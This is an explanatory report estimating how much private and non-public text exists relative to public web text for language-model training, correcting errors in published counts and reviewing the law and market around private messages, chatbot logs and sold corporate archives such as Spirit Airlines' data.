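# The size of private and non-public text compared with public web text

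## What is being compared, and why it matters for AI training

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it. Most of that text has come from the public web, meaning pages anyone can open without logging in. Each generation of models has needed more text, and researchers have tried to estimate when the supply will run short. People who doubt that the shortage matters often point to text that the public cannot see. They say that emails, private messages, closed social platforms and company records hold ten or more times as much text as the public web, and that developers could use this text once public text runs out.

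People most often support this claim by linking to *Will we run out of data* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published the paper and rewrote it in 2024 with new estimates, which are the ones in use today. They put non-public text at about five times the indexed web (the part of the web that search engines list), not ten times.

A ratio also does not settle whether non-public text could postpone data exhaustion, the point at which a single training run would use all the usable public text. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall* (2025) argues that it could. The paper takes Epoch's date of 2028 as the limit for public data, then turns to the resources of phones and other edge devices. Judging this argument requires comparing the same kind of quantity, in the same unit, for public and non-public text.

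### Tokens, stocks and flows

The unit of comparison is the token, a short string that is either a word or part of one. Software splits text into tokens before a model reads it. In a sample of web pages, Villalobos and colleagues found about 4.4 characters per token and 5.5 per word (counting the space), so a token is about 0.8 English words. Across the texts and tokenizers they tried, from novels to computer code to modern Chinese poetry, the rate ranged from about 2 to 5 characters per token. Using the English rate to convert a count of messages in many languages therefore introduces some error, though other sources of error are much larger.

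The size of a training set is conventionally the number of distinct tokens in it, so a model trained four times on the same trillion tokens has a training set of one trillion. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) follows this convention.

Measurements of text can also differ in whether they describe a stock or a flow. A stock is all the text in storage at a given time, and a flow is the text that people produce in a period such as a day or a year. Statistics about messaging are nearly always flows (billions of messages a day), while estimates of the web are stocks, and it is easy to divide one by the other by mistake. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. The top of that range is about as large as their estimate for the entire indexed web. The two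 estimates are consistent because much of what people upload goes to places that search engines do not list, and old pages disappear. Most studies find that between 2% and 16% of web links break each year.

Why do developers want so much text in the first place? Experiments on scaling have shown that a model improves predictably as its size, its training text and its computing budget grow together. Villalobos and colleagues use a rule from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022: for a given budget, the best results come from about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If *C* is the total number of operations and *D* the number of tokens, the two facts together give

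*D* = √(20*C* / 6)

so that a hundred times more computing calls for ten times more text. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Epoch expected around 2028, would want about 400 trillion tokens. The historical record points the same way. Across some 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

### How much public text there is

Epoch's paper has three estimates that people cite for "the web", and they differ by a factor of more than twenty.

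| Stock of text | Central estimate (tokens) | 95% range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion | A free archive of web pages, the source of most open training sets |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion | Pages that search engines list |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion | The indexed web plus text that search engines cannot reach |

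The middle figure, 510 trillion tokens, is Epoch's main measure of public text. Its inputs are 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which give about 440 trillion tokens when simply multiplied out. The published figure is instead the median of a simulation that draws each input from its range of uncertainty. The page count could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion, and the bytes per token anywhere from 2 to 5, where a lower value means more tokens. These lopsided ranges probably pull the median up.

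Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of pages. Villalobos and colleagues could not count the pages in Google's index directly, so they took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a clean collection of web pages and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Each word yields a noisy estimate, and they pooled all of them. The method is sensible but fragile. They used Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words, so using the search page would have roughly halved the estimate. They also used Google's index as a stand-in for the indexed web, and they expect the two sizes to match only to within a factor of two to five.

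The estimate for Common Crawl is more reliable because anyone can download the collection. It holds about 75 billion distinct addresses, and the same calculation (7,000 bytes a page, 4 bytes a token) gives the 130 trillion tokens in the table. The paper also describes Common Crawl as a collection of over 250 billion pages, the same number as the estimate for Google's index, but that larger figure cannot be a count of distinct addresses.

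The whole-web figure of 3,100 trillion comes from a different method. Epoch started from the flow of text in 2024, scaled it to the number of internet users in each other year, and added up the years. This assumes that the average user has always written as much as in 2024, which is doubtful for early years such as 1998. The total also includes the "deep web", the part that search engines cannot reach, whose largest components are closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The figure therefore cannot be used as the amount of public text in a ratio of private to public text, because it already includes some of the private text.

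Subtracting the indexed web from the whole leaves about 2,600 trillion tokens, which is one way to arrive at "five times". But both estimates are rough and come from different methods. The paper is also inconsistent, describing the indexed web as small relative to the deep web in its main text but as roughly comparable to it in an appendix.

How fast the public stock grows is also uncertain. By the same word-frequency method, Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, which is odd given how many new pages appear. Epoch settled on growth of between 0 and 10% a year. Since then, AI has generated much of the new material. The firm Graphite, cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that AI had generated just over half of newly published online content by the start of 2025. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, found signs of AI generation in about a third of new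 web pages. By either estimate, the human-written part of the public stock is growing more slowly than the web.

### From raw text to usable text

All the figures so far are raw counts. Much of the web is spam, boilerplate and near-copies, and models perform better when trained without it. Epoch therefore adjusts the raw count in two ways to estimate an effective stock.

The first adjustment is for quality. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. The low end reflects a 2023 experiment by Marion and colleagues, who used ordinary filtering to cut Common Crawl text to 20% of its original size, then got their best results by discarding half of the remainder. Training again on the best 10% worked at least as well as adding the rest.

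Repetition has the opposite effect. A developer can train a model on the same text several times, and each pass teaches the model something, though less than new text would. Work by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 suggests that repetition can make a training set as useful as one at most 3 to 15 times its size. Epoch caps this multiplier at 5 because reaching the higher values would take a very large number of passes, and developers typically make one to four.

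About a fifth of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, or about 100 trillion, is distinct, usable text. Repeating that text enough to triple its training value gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) report this figure, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, in a summary also titled *Will we run out of data*.

Private text would need the same adjustment before anyone could compare it with that figure, because chat logs also contain duplicates and junk. Dividing raw private text by effective public text overstates the relative size of private text by a factor of about 1.7 (510/300).

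### The exhaustion forecast

Epoch's 2024 forecast put exhaustion between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% range), with a median of 2028. A simple calculation roughly reproduces the median. The largest training sets in early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and if they grew 2.4 times a year, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Epoch's model also averages this trend with a projection of how much computing power developers will be able to afford, but it gives about the same date.

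The date comes sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule calls for. They do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. The stock would last until 2027 with overtraining by a factor of 5, and only until 2025 with a factor of 100. Both Fortune (2024) and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall* wrongly describe overtraining as going over the same data many times, which would make the stock last longer.

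In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality because they assumed good training text was roughly half web pages and half books, papers and similar sources. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could beat such curated collections. Villalobos and colleagues say this raised their estimate fivefold, and the findings on repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. The date moved back four years because opinion changed about which text was usable.

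Epoch does not appear to have revised the forecast since. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, puts the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, with training sets growing slightly faster, at 2.7 times a year, and concludes that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030. Epoch also expects synthetic data (text that models generate) and images, audio and video to keep training going regardless. In 2026 Stanford HAI was still citing the range of 2026 to 2032. That period has begun, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether any model has reached the limit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training set sizes for several of their largest models.

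### What counts as non-public text

Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that we have reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* objects that almost all AI models learned from the public web, so at most the public data has run out. OpenMined has an interest in drawing this distinction because it builds tools for working with private data, but the distinction is correct.

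Non-public text comes in three kinds. Closed-platform text consists of posts and comments on sites such as Facebook, which mostly require a login and which search engines mostly do not list. Reddit counts as public because it is open and indexed. Private messages are emails and instant messages between particular people. Internal records are an organisation's own documents, emails, work chats and support tickets. These categories can overlap. Work email is an internal record, but any estimate of the world's email will already include it, so adding internal records to that estimate would count it twice.

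Villalobos and colleagues make rough estimates for closed platforms, instant messages and email, but no separate estimate for internal records. Their paper therefore cannot support a claim about how much text companies hold.

They also left non-public text out of the main forecast because training on it would seriously violate the privacy of people who wrote without expecting such a use, and would probably meet legal challenges. They added that social media posts are probably of much lower quality than web pages, that the quality of instant messages is poorly documented, and that the text is split among competing companies, so no single training run is likely to get all of it. Even counting every token of non-public text, they expected a delay of only about a year and a half.

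These objections are judgements, and the authors did not measure any of them. In the same paper, they write that data from social media and messaging apps could be a significant and valuable resource, but that the risks may outweigh the benefits. Poor quality would make the text less useful to anyone who had it, while law and scattered ownership limit who can have it. Those limits affect developers unevenly. Meta already holds what people have written on Facebook and Instagram, while a developer without its own platform starts with no such text.

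## How to count private text from message volumes

Nobody has an inventory of the world's private messages. Every estimate of them starts from the number of messages people send in a day and multiplies up:

stock in tokens = messages per day × share that is unique × words per message ÷ words per token × days of history × share stored

The second term removes spam and repeat copies. The last two turn a daily flow into a stock, which matters a great deal. The blog Educating Silicon estimated in May 2024 that phone calls worldwide carry about 1.9 trillion words a day, roughly three times as many as instant messages. Almost nobody keeps recordings of calls, so they add almost nothing to the stock.

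That blog post and an appendix to Epoch's paper, published a month later, are the two main counts of private messages. The table lists their inputs. The bottom row corrects errors in the calculations but keeps the other assumptions.

| Step | Instant messages, Educating Silicon | Instant messages, Villalobos and colleagues | Email, Educating Silicon | Email, Villalobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
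| Messages per day | 200 billion | 100 billion | 350 billion | 300 billion |
| Share unique | 50% | 100% | about 3% | 10% |
| Words per message | 5.85 | 5.66 | 50 | 50 |
| Tokens per message | 7.8 | 4.5 | 67 | 62.5 |
| History | 3 years | about 6 years (implied) | 5 years | 1 year |
| Share stored | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Published stock (tokens) | 650 trillion | over 1,000 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 625 trillion |
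| Corrected stock (tokens) | 650 trillion | 1,600 trillion | 1,600 trillion | 3,100 trillion |

### Errors in the two counts

In Epoch's count of instant messages, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied by 0.8 words per token when they should have divided. They got 4.5 tokens for a message of 5.66 words, but the correct figure is about 7. At 100 billion messages a day, this correction raises the yearly total from the published 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues do not say how many years of history they assumed, but their total of over 1,000 trillion tokens implies about six. Six years at the corrected rate is nearly 1,600 trillion.

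A bigger problem is that they compare one year of email with the accumulated stock of text on the deep web. They assume that people send about 100 trillion emails a year, that 10% are unique, and that each has 50 words, which gives 625 trillion tokens. But people keep email for years. With the five years of history that Educating Silicon assumes, the stock of email would be about 3,100 trillion tokens.

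The blog post contains a smaller arithmetic error. Its author removes 85% of 350 billion daily emails as spam and writes that 45 billion remain, but the correct figure is 52.5 billion. Removing 75% of the remainder to account for emails with several recipients leaves 13 billion a day, not 11 billion. With the error corrected and some rounding down undone, the stock of email comes to about 1,600 trillion tokens.

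The two published counts of private messages, 1,850 trillion tokens and about 1,600 trillion, are close only by coincidence, so they don't confirm each other. After correction, they are about 2,250 trillion and 4,700 trillion tokens.

### The inputs nobody has measured

Several inputs to the calculation are close to guesses. For example, it is unclear whether messaging companies count messages sent or messages received. If they count messages received, one message to a group of ten, including the sender, adds nine to the total. Meta reported in 2023 that its apps handled over 140 billion messages a day. Educating Silicon notes that this is about 40 for each of 3.5 billion users, considers that too many for people to have written, and halves the figure.

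*WhatsApp usage patterns and prediction of demographic characteristics* (Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues, 2018) allows a rough check on the halving. The study copied message logs from the phones of 111 people, with the text scrambled so that only features such as length, timing and group size remained. Of the 6.4 million messages sent and received, 58% were in chats with three or more members. If all of those chats had five members, then of every 100 message copies on phones, 42 would come from two-person chats (21 messages and 21 deliveries) and 58 from groups (about 12 messages and 46 deliveries). That makes 33 messages for 67 deliveries, or about half. If the groups had 20 members, the share would fall below a third. So halving is reasonable if Meta counts deliveries and most groups are small. If Meta counts messages sent, no reduction is needed and the blog's total for instant messages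 doubles.

Epoch takes its figure for message length from the same study, which is a weak basis for a worldwide average. Rosenfeld and colleagues recruited participants largely through campus advertisements, all of them aged 18 to 34, and excluded anyone with fewer than ten chat groups. Message length also varies with language. Educating Silicon puts the average post on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, at 38 words, compared with 6 for a tweet.

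Email volumes are less well documented. The blog's author could find no clear origin for the figure of 350 billion emails a day, and the most official-looking source was a small consultancy's report that gave no method. Estimates of the share that is spam range from 50% to 85%. The author used the high end, which gives a stock of 1,600 trillion tokens. The low end would raise the stock to 5,300 trillion, but would also mean that the average internet user writes about eight emails a day, which seems too many.

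Both email estimates assume 50 words per email, which Educating Silicon describes as consistent with the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose staff mailboxes are a standard research collection. But in another appendix, Villalobos and colleagues report that a sample of about 1,000 Enron emails averaged 1,618 characters, which is nearly 300 words or about 470 tokens. Quoted text probably explains much of the difference, because a reply often includes the whole earlier conversation. Using the longer figure would multiply either estimate by about seven, but much of the extra text would be repeated.

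Deletion lowers the amount of stored text. The blog's author guesses that companies store 75% of instant messages, since some apps delete them and others back them up by default, and that about three years' worth exists. For email, the author guesses five years per user, despite still having some emails from more than two decades ago. The totals are proportional to these numbers, so assuming ten years of email instead of five would double the email total.

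Meta's daily message count rose from 100 billion in 2020 to 140 billion in 2023. Putting the newer figure into Epoch's corrected calculation gives 2,200 trillion tokens, but this estimate is too high because it applies the 2023 rate to earlier years, when people sent fewer messages. Both counts predate most of the growth in conversations with chatbots. By mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending around 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined. If a prompt averaged 50 words, they would contain about a fifth as many words as people write to each other in instant messages.

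### Closed platforms and internal records

For closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch instead estimated the text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, and divided each figure by the site's share of global web traffic. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic give a total of about 3,000 trillion tokens, while Reddit's 0.6 trillion and 0.44% give 140 trillion. The published figure of 760 trillion is the geometric mean of the four results (the fourth root of their product). They warn that such estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

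None of the four platform calculations is correct as printed. Facebook's inputs (3 billion users, each writing one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month) give 7 trillion tokens a year, not 10 trillion. Twitter's give 1 trillion, not 1.5 trillion. Instagram's 66,000 posts a minute are about 100 million a day. The paper misprints this as 100 million a year, but even the daily figure yields less text than the paper reports. Reddit's inputs give 5 billion tokens a year, but the paper states 75 billion, so either the inputs or the result must be badly wrong. Epoch included Reddit, a public site, only as a check. Redoing the other three calculations without it gives a mean of about 780 trillion, which is close to the published number because the mistakes happen to cancel.

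The method itself is harder to fix, because it treats a site's share of visits as its share of the world's text. There is little reason to expect the two to match for a site where people mostly look at photographs. Dividing by traffic share also gives an estimate for the whole web, including public pages, rather than for closed platforms alone. Adding up estimates for individual platforms gives a much smaller total. Educating Silicon puts Facebook posts at 140 trillion tokens, Weibo at 38 trillion and Twitter at 11 trillion, or about 190 trillion together. That total excludes Instagram and probably also replies on Facebook.

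The two figures for Facebook, 100 trillion and 140 trillion, are similar but give each other little support, because one assumes that a user posts once a month and the other almost once a day. The blog's rate comes from Facebook's statement that it had 2 trillion searchable posts in 2015, and the blog's author suspects that people have posted less since.

Like Epoch's paper, the blog gives no overall figure for internal records. It leaves out company documents because people write far more emails than documents. This is plausible for office workers, but the reasoning doesn't cover support tickets or automatically generated reports. Private source code can be estimated from the total amount of code ever written, which is put at 1 to 3 trillion lines. At about 10 tokens a line, that is 10 to 30 trillion tokens, most of it private, which is tiny compared with email. Counting other internal records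 directly would require inventories from many companies, and these rarely become public (the archive of Spirit Airlines is an exception).

### The ratio depends on the denominator

The ratio of private to public text also depends on which public total is used as the divisor. The next table gives ratios for three private totals. The first is the blog's published figure for private messages. The other two add Epoch's 760 trillion for closed platforms to its figures for messages and email, one as published and the other as corrected above.

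| Public text | Size (tokens) | Private messages, Educating Silicon (1,850 trillion) | All non-public text, Villalobos and colleagues, as published (2,400 trillion) | The same, corrected (5,500 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 3.6 times | 4.7 times | 11 times |
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 14 times | 18 times | 42 times |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 123 times | 160 times | 370 times |

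The 1,850 trillion tokens of private text are either under 4 times or over 120 times the size of the public web, depending on the row. FineWeb is a training set of English text filtered from Common Crawl, so its row compares unfiltered private text in every language with filtered public text in English. Filtering the private text equally hard and adding comparable non-English pages to the public set would return the ratio to about 14, the same as for unfiltered Common Crawl. FineWeb also keeps many duplicates on purpose. Removing them would leave only 3 to 4 trillion tokens and inflate the ratio to about 500.

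The indexed web is the fairest of the three denominators, since Common Crawl is only part of it. The corrected Epoch total of 5,500 trillion is eleven times the indexed web, which supports the popular claim that there is ten times as much private text as public text. The published total does not support that claim. But the corrected total assumes that all of Meta's 100 billion daily messages are distinct and that nobody deletes anything. The blog's allowances for group copies, spam, multiple recipients and deletion reduce it to about 2,500 trillion, or five times the indexed web. Five is easier to defend than eleven because group copies and deletions certainly exist, even if their size is a guess. The size of the indexed web is also uncertain. Over Epoch's 95% range for it, the blog's figure of 1,850 trillion could be anywhere from slightly smaller than the public text to 14 times as large.

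### "Two orders of magnitude"

Some authors claim far more than tenfold. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from an academic group, the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe a "private web" of email, health data and financial records about 100 times larger than the public web. Juels and Koushanfar (2024) made the same claim about the deep web in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*. Ari Juels is also an editor of the survey, and both works cite the same two references.

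One of the references, *A Bibliometric Analysis of Deep Web Research during 1997-2019* (Rai, Singh and Varma, 2020), counts and classifies 1,995 publications about the deep web but does not measure the web itself. Its introduction repeats figures from the other reference, *The Deep Web* (Bergman, 2001), so Bergman's paper is the only source for the whole claim.

That paper is a white paper from BrightPlanet, which sold technology for searching databases, and the journal that reprinted it noted that it was designed as a marketing tool. In March 2000 the company estimated that the deep web held 7,500 terabytes and the surface web 19, and said the deep web was 400 to 550 times larger. By "deep web" Bergman meant searchable databases, such as those of the US Census Bureau and the Patent and Trademark Office, whose pages appeared only in response to a query. About 95% of this material was free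 and open to the public. The study left out email and deliberately excluded company intranets, so it measured almost none of what Allen and colleagues mean by the private web.

The ratio is doubtful even as an estimate of databases in 2000. Its denominator is a surface web of one billion pages, although the paper describes a newer estimate of 2.5 billion as probably more accurate. Using the newer estimate would cut the ratio of documents from 550 to 220. The sizes also include formatting code, which made up 44% of a typical page.

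If private text today were a hundred times the size of the indexed web, it would total 51,000 trillion tokens, or about 7 million words for each of some 5.5 billion internet users. At the rates Educating Silicon estimates, the average user writes about 200 words of messages and email a day and would need nearly a century to write that much. Machine-generated records might make up the difference, but neither of the works that claim a hundredfold ratio counts them.

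### "A million times more data"

The largest claim comes from *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, by Andrew Trask, who directs OpenMined, and Lacey Strahm, its head of policy. They note that the largest known training sets hold a few hundred terabytes at most, while the world has digitized 180 to 200 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). They later say that this makes the ratio about a billion, so the million in the title is a cautious figure.

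The 180 zettabytes cover data of every kind, including video, images and sensor readings. At 4 bytes a token, 3,000 trillion tokens of text take up only 12 petabytes, about one part in 15 million of that total. The million-fold figure therefore compares mostly video and other non-text data with text, so it doesn't show that language models have plenty of text left.

It is also unclear whether 180 zettabytes is a stock. Trask and Strahm treat it as one, and one source they link forecasts how much data the world would store by 2025. However, a 2018 report by the market research firm IDC, which Epoch's paper cites, put all data "created, captured, or replicated" in a year at 33 zettabytes. If the 180 zettabyte figure continues that series, it is a yearly flow that counts every copy separately, and much of that data no longer exists.

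Trask and Strahm would probably answer that counting text misses their point. They argue that private data is valuable for its health records, financial transactions, industrial sensor readings, unpublished research data and supply-chain records. Organizations continually check this data because they depend on it, so even a small fraction could be very valuable for specialized AI. This argument is reasonable, and the token counts don't refute it, since a hospital's scans may be more useful to a diagnostic model than any number of emails.

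A large number of bytes is weak evidence that data is useful for training a language model. Villalobos and colleagues looked at a similar case, the several million terabytes of data that astronomy and genomics were expected to produce each year. At face value this is about 10¹⁸ tokens, roughly a thousand times their estimate for text. They left it out of their forecast because such data is highly repetitive and noisy, and because nobody knows how much a language model would learn from it.

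## How much non-public text can be obtained, and under what law

A developer can use private text only if someone who holds it can read it and may lawfully pass it on or train on it. Encryption, privacy law, copyright and the holder's own promises all restrict this. Private messages are the largest part of non-public text and the hardest to obtain. Company records are much easier to obtain, at least in the United States, and AI companies already train on people's conversations with chatbots.

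### Private messages and closed platforms

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message. WhatsApp uses it for all personal messages, and Meta began making it the default on Messenger in December 2023. Meta's apps carry about 70% of the instant messages in Educating Silicon's count, or about 450 trillion of the blog's 650 trillion tokens. The amount Meta cannot read is probably somewhat smaller, because older Messenger chats and most Instagram messages are not end-to-end encrypted.

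Email providers, by contrast, can technically read nearly all the mail they store, so the obstacles are legal. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to forbid outsiders from intercepting or storing communications without the consent of "the users concerned". Since December 2020 this has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone companies. An email has at least two users, and a Gmail customer who accepts Google's terms can't consent for a correspondent who uses another provider. In 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exemption so that message services could keep scanning for child abuse material, which is much easier to justify than training a commercial model.

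American federal law is looser. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that offers email to the public may not disclose the contents of messages unless the sender or a recipient consents. The Act does not stop the company from reading mail on its own servers. Google could not sell its users' mail to another developer without consent, but the Act alone would not prevent Google from training on it. Wiretapping laws also restrict intercepting messages in transit, and California's requires the consent of everyone in the conversation.

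In Europe, developers must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and it may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. According to PPC Land (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, concluded in July 2026 that consent will most probably not work for collecting data on the scale of AI training. The usual alternative is "legitimate interests", which applies if a developer needs the data to pursue a lawful interest and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. The Board accepted this basis in principle in a December 2024 opinion on AI models, but it told regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data, and few people expect their letters to be used to train a chatbot.

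In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request for an emergency order to stop Meta from training on the posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, but its ruling was preliminary and covered only posts that users had made public. Meta had also announced its plan and let people object. Almost none of this reasoning applies to private messages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state expressly that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI training, but the proposal would leave in place the ePrivacy rule on the confidentiality of messages.

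Copyright also complicates the use of private text, because the writer of a letter or email normally owns the copyright in it, while the recipient owns only the copy. Users usually license their posts to a platform through its terms of service, but a mailbox also contains much text by people who never agreed to those terms. American judges have treated some AI training as fair use, an exception to copyright, but courts have traditionally protected unpublished writing more strongly than published work.

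The large platforms have also made promises about private messages:

- Meta says it does not train its models on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI.
- Google says it does not use the contents of Gmail to train its Gemini models.
- Microsoft says it does not train its foundation models on the documents and emails of its business customers.
- LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, trains on profiles and public posts unless members opt out, but says it excludes private messages.

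Some users doubt these assurances. In January 2025 a LinkedIn subscriber sued the company, alleging that it had shared private messages for AI training, but dropped the case within days after LinkedIn provided evidence that it had not. In November 2025 a Gmail user sued Google in California, alleging that it had switched on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without proper consent. That complaint is mainly about Gemini's access to messages rather than training on them. A company could change its policy, but in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission warned that quietly rewriting terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

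If these statements are true, the private messages that make up most of the worldwide counts currently add almost nothing to general training sets. Meta does already train on some closed-platform text, namely adults' public posts and comments. But the estimates for Facebook also include posts that only friends can see, and Meta has not published how much of the text is public.

### Conversations with chatbots

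AI companies hold a newer kind of private text, the conversations people have with their models. The company can read these chats and is a party to them, so rules against eavesdropping by outsiders are less of an obstacle, and it writes the terms for using them. OpenAI trains on chats from ChatGPT's consumer versions unless the user turns this off, but doesn't train on business customers' chats by default. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats.

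ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025. If the average prompt is 50 words long, that comes to about 57 trillion tokens a year, nearly four times the size of FineWeb. The prompt length is a guess, and an average of 20 words would give 23 trillion. Opt-outs, business accounts and deleted chats reduce the usable amount. The models' replies would add more text, but developers can generate text like that whenever they want.

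Even a fraction of this flow would give a single company a large source of text that rivals could not easily copy. The GDPR still applies, and users often paste in emails and documents that other people wrote, which raises some of the same problems as private messages.

### The market in company records

Employers face fewer limits in the United States. They can read work email, and they usually own the copyright in what their staff write for the job. The Stored Communications Act bans disclosure only by services offered to the public, so the ban doesn't cover a firm's internal mail system. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that no federal law bans the sale of workers' data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Another lawyer, Greg Ewing, called the data "legally radioactive", and Ajunwa thinks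 employers should get workers' express consent before selling it.

AI labs began seeking these records in 2025, mainly to train agents for office work, and failed startups were willing to sell them. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps companies shut down, opened a marketplace for their data in April 2026. By October it had handled more than 150 deals, and it expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. That is probably $50,000 to $70,000 a deal. Keelan Miskell, the founder of a crypto startup, received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its workspace files and Slack messages. The transcription company cielo24 got "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of records, according to a Forbes article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

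Buyers also approach companies that have not failed. Eight days after the AI startup Warmly announced that HubSpot was acquiring it, the data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for its Slack messages, code history, files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's founder refused that offer and several later ones, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报. Protege, which helps companies decide whether they can sell their data, had handled at least $100 million in deals by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. WIRED reviewed brokers' pitches offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). In those pitches, the brokers also cited more than $45 billion in spending by AI labs on private data, but brokers have a reason to make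 the market sound large.

A company can sell only the rights it has. Its archive contains emails from customers and suppliers, who keep the copyright in what they wrote and may have confidentiality agreements with the company. In Europe the GDPR adds another barrier. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models, and notes that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had a right to sell.

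### The Spirit Airlines sale

The best-documented sale is of corporate data from Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction on August 14 with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor was the backup bidder at $7.5 million. PhocusWire reports that Mercor had offered $10 million on condition that it could remove the personal details itself, but the sellers preferred an outside firm. Another data company, Micro1, offered $12.5 million after the deadline, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026).

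According to the sale documents described by PPC Land, the sale excluded customer profiles, loyalty accounts and recordings of calls to customer service, but included emails, Teams messages, files, software and the records of 175,658 employees going back to 1986. Before delivery, an outside firm had to "deidentify" the data, meaning remove or alter anything that could link it to a particular consumer. Google would pay the firm and had a say in choosing it. The firm also had to preserve the links between records in different databases. Those links make the archive more useful, since a buyer can follow one problem through tickets, emails and code, but they also make it easier to identify people.

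Ch-aviation (2026) reports that the flight attendants' union objected on this ground. According to Fortune (2026), the union also complained that employee data was more confidential than customer data but got much less protection. The court's privacy reviewer had recommended approval, but that review covered only customers. Google said it was not buying any personal information. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell pointed out that in disputes over its search data, Google had argued that truly anonymising data is nearly impossible.

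The union withdrew its objection on November 9 after winning substantial changes. The revised sale leaves out medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information and grievance records (Vasile, 2026, *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data*). Google may not try to identify anyone, and an independent assessor, chosen with the union's involvement, must review the deidentified data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17 and found that the procedures complied with applicable data protection law (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

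American companies can therefore sell an archive of this size, but the approval is weak evidence about whether a European company could. The sale agreement used California's standard for deidentified data and a federal standard for health records. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted a stricter test of anonymity. Data can fail it if someone could use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person, even without isolating that person's record. An archive that keeps its internal links might well fail this test.

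### How much text the Spirit archive holds

Most press reports said Google was buying 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. The August schedule also listed about 38 million items in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that a court filing released in November gave higher figures of 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million files. Smalley's report on the approval still used the August figures.

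The higher email count, 1.9 billion, is more believable than the lower one, 100 million. According to the August schedule, the emails came from 80,000 accounts and dated from 2018. The lower count works out to 1,250 emails per account, or about one every two and a half days. The higher count works out to about eight a day, which seems reasonable for a working mailbox, even allowing for accounts that were open for only part of the period. The August figures for emails and Teams messages are also suspiciously round, although the schedule's figure for OneDrive items is exact to the last digit. However, the higher total may include the same email once for every recipient's mailbox.

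The table converts both sets of counts into tokens, using the same 50 words per email and 5.66 words per chat message as the worldwide estimates, and an assumed 1,000 tokens per file.

| Material | Tokens per item | August count | August tokens | November count | November tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 62.5 | 100 million | 6 billion | 1.9 billion | 119 billion |
| Teams messages | 7 | 500 million | 3.5 billion | 664 million | 4.6 billion |
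| Files | 1,000 | 38 million | 38 billion | 91 million | 91 billion |
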